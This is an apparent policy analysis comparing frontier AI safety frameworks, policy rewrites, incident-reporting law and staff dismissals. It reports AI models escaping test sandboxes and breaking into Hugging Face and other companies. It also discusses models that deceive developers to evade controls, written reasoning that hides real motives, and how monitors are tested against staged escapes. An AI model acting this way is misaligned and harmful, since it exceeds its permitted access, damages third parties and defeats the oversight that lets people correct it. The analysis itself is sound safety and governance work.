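| | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google, April 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds | Known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | "Tracked" levels for significant harm and "critical" levels for severe harm | "High" and "Critical" levels |
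| Result of crossing one | Company plans, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry | A review of the remaining risk, with a safety case at critical levels | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group |

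Some thresholds are hard to measure. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July version makes clear that the threshold isn't met if AI merely keeps progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not meet an earlier version of this threshold, but said that such judgments were "more subjective than we would like".

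Google also sets alert thresholds, which, like the lab's 40% trigger, are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. But Google may choose the specific safeguards only once a model reaches that level, which leaves less time to build and test them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the new tracked levels but calls the governance section thin. That section is one paragraph long and names no decision-maker.

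A more serious weakness is that Google requires its safeguards against misuse, including hacking, only for external release. A month after Google published this version of the framework, its models broke into three companies during a partner's tests. Google does require a separate review of high-risk internal uses once a model's stealth or research ability reaches a set level.

OpenAI had a similar problem with its threshold for hacking. It said in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra was the first model it had designated Critical. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July therefore hadn't been designated Critical, and the stricter rules for development didn't apply to them. Either the threshold was too high to prevent an escape, or OpenAI had not recognized how capable those models were.

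In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage, with sandboxes during research, close monitoring during internal use and protection against misuse after release. Organizing safeguards by stage is a better starting point for a coverage check than listing dangerous abilities.

### Safeguards that came before harm

In October 2024 Anthropic published plans for stronger protections, which it called ASL-3, for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The plans included filters that check requests and answers as the model writes, slower checks of whole conversations, and fake model weights as bait for thieves. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed the protections, though it hadn't established that it did.

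This is a clear case of anticipatory design. The plans are dated and specific enough for an engineer to act on, and nobody is known to have carried out an attack with Claude's help beforehand. The case is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company builds, which is the third of the four levels. It doesn't show that the filters reduced harm, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without them. The filters also had a gap that Anthropic took eleven months to notice, so even a safeguard built early can fail the coverage check.

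In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to only a limited group of organizations. This gave defenders some time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The benefit is plausible, but nobody can measure it. The restriction addressed only what outsiders might do with the model and didn't cover the risk from tests like the one that month in which an Anthropic model broke into a real organization.

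OpenAI's Astra is a mixed case. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in the model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. It had written the threshold more than a year earlier, so in this respect the trigger worked as intended. But the announcement came less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and the company gave both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for its stronger safeguards. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how strong those safeguards would have been without the incident.

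### When developers rewrite their own thresholds

A company that sets its own threshold can move it when a model gets close to it. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and Google DeepMind has published four since May 2024.

Some of the changes to Anthropic's policy are large. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic first committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In May 2025, it still described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In the 2026 version, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

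OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. In April 2025, it said it would release high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar (Fortune, 2025). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

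Anthropic's main reason is that one company's caution may not make the world safer. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would be less able to do safety research. Google similarly says some safeguards are much less valuable unless the whole industry adopts them.

This argument is reasonable, but each company can cite the others as its reason for going ahead, even if all of them would prefer to slow down. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before finding out what the consequences of keeping it would be. It kept some conditional promises. For instance, it will delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and can't make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals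 pose similar risks, its board and an independent trust must approve the decision.

Its other reason is that early rules were sometimes bad. Anthropic found specific lists of future safeguards too rigid, and in 2024 it published four ways it had fallen short of its own policy. For example, one set of tests was three days late, and others lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. These shortfalls were minor, and few companies publish such a list. But in three of the four cases, Anthropic responded partly by changing the policy's text. Each change may have been right, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the company was fixing a bad rule or making its rules easier to follow.

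The NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA after experiments suggested that the danger was small. A developer that relaxes a threshold could likewise publish evidence that the old threshold was too strict, before it has a model that would cross the old threshold. About a week before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic revised its standard for protecting model weights so that it no longer had to guard against sophisticated insiders. It argued that theft by a few employees wasn't the main way its models might contribute to a weapon. The argument may be correct, but the timing made it less persuasive.

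The frameworks also differ in how sure a company must be that its safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards set no required level of assurance. A company could therefore keep the same threshold but lower its standard for adequate protection. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies it compared, but such a condition does little to constrain a company if the company alone decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

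### Stopping work within 30 minutes

OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts removes some of staff's discretion over when to stop a training run or test. According to Fortune (2026), the monitoring software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they have to pause the run or test.

As in a safety case, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI's alert on 27 June was correct, so the new rule would have required a pause if someone had classed the alert as severe. But the responders misjudged how serious the behaviour was. A lab could make this mistake less likely by listing behaviour that always counts as severe, such as any unauthorized internet access.

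An hour's delay may also be too long. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. If the actions were spread evenly over ten hours, about 1,700 would have happened during an hour's delay. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut down runs automatically.

False alarms will make the rule harder to keep. Suppose the monitor raises 20 severe alerts a week, all of them false, and staff can clear nine in ten within the half hour. Two runs will then stop unnecessarily every week. Managers may tolerate this in the first month after an incident but resent it a year later, so the lab should decide in advance how many unnecessary stops it will accept.

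OpenAI has also said that clearer rules are needed on who can stop a run or approve a restart, and that it is writing them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should also be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as a goal, and the framework that would make this a rule was still unfinished.

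### Disclosure, dissent and the October dismissals

The deadlines OpenAI set in September for disclosing incidents, six or 12 business days, apply only to the simpler cases. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer, according to Fried and Sabin, who give no deadline for them. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in would probably be one of these. Any employee can flag a case for review and take it to senior leaders if overruled. That process might have brought the May sighting to the people who could respond.

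Employees will use such a route only if they think it is safe. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

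The researchers dispute this. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

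Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the policies and the messages. The accounts could both be partly true, because someone can break a rule on confidential information while doing useful safety work. Even if OpenAI was right about all three, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. An engineer who sees something odd in a test and isn't sure what they may tell an outside assessor now has a stronger reason to say nothing.

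Clear written rules on what staff may share would protect the company and its employees. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organizations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols for these assessments cover discussions with employees and dispute resolution.

Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible violations anonymously, either to the officer responsible for the policy or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. The company also promises to protect them from retaliation, update the board quarterly, and show complete risk reports to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, it promised those reports to all staff with regular clearance. The provisions are good as written, but they will matter most in a dispute that the company would prefer to avoid.

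### What the law requires developers to report

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Three of the four kinds of incident it lists involve actual harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, a death or injury from loss of control, and a catastrophe. Booth's figures of 50 people or $1 billion come from the law's definition of a catastrophe. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

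Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the sort of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. However, the exclusion is for tests designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, but would still have to show deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

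New York's RAISE Act has a similarly high threshold, according to Booth, but a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It comes closest to covering the July incident because it includes cybersecurity breaches in which nobody is hurt. It's still uncertain whether the code applies, since an unreleased model did most of the damage.

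OpenAI disclosed its role within a day, much faster than California's law would have required, while Google waited until September to confirm its own break-ins. A law that covers only severe harm makes no difference in either case, and it leaves out most near misses, which other developers could learn from before anyone is hurt.

Lowering the threshold too far would overwhelm regulators with tens of thousands of reports, most about episodes that caused no known harm. A narrower rule could require a confidential report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to another organization's systems. Only about a dozen such cases from 2026 are publicly known, so the burden would be small. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that the work isn't finished.

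### Retesting safeguards as models change

For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tool use. Its 30-minute rule depends heavily on that monitoring. But according to Fortune, research by Anthropic and others has found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives.

That weakness could grow if a newer model can solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning, or can control what its reasoning reveals. Similarly, Anthropic does not guarantee that it will always be able to make a strong case that its models won't commit sabotage, because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

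A monitor can therefore become less effective without anyone changing it. The lab that staged 40 escapes in May can't assume that its monitor will still catch 90% of them when a new model arrives in August. The lab has to repeat the test on the new model's behaviour, with and without giving the monitor access to the model's reasoning, and decide beforehand how low the catch rate can fall before it stops running that model.

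The test also needs enough trials to show a decline. If the monitor catches 36 of 40 escapes in May and 30 of 40 in August, the difference could plausibly be chance. With 200 trials each month, the same fall in the catch rate, from 180 caught to 150, almost certainly wouldn't be.
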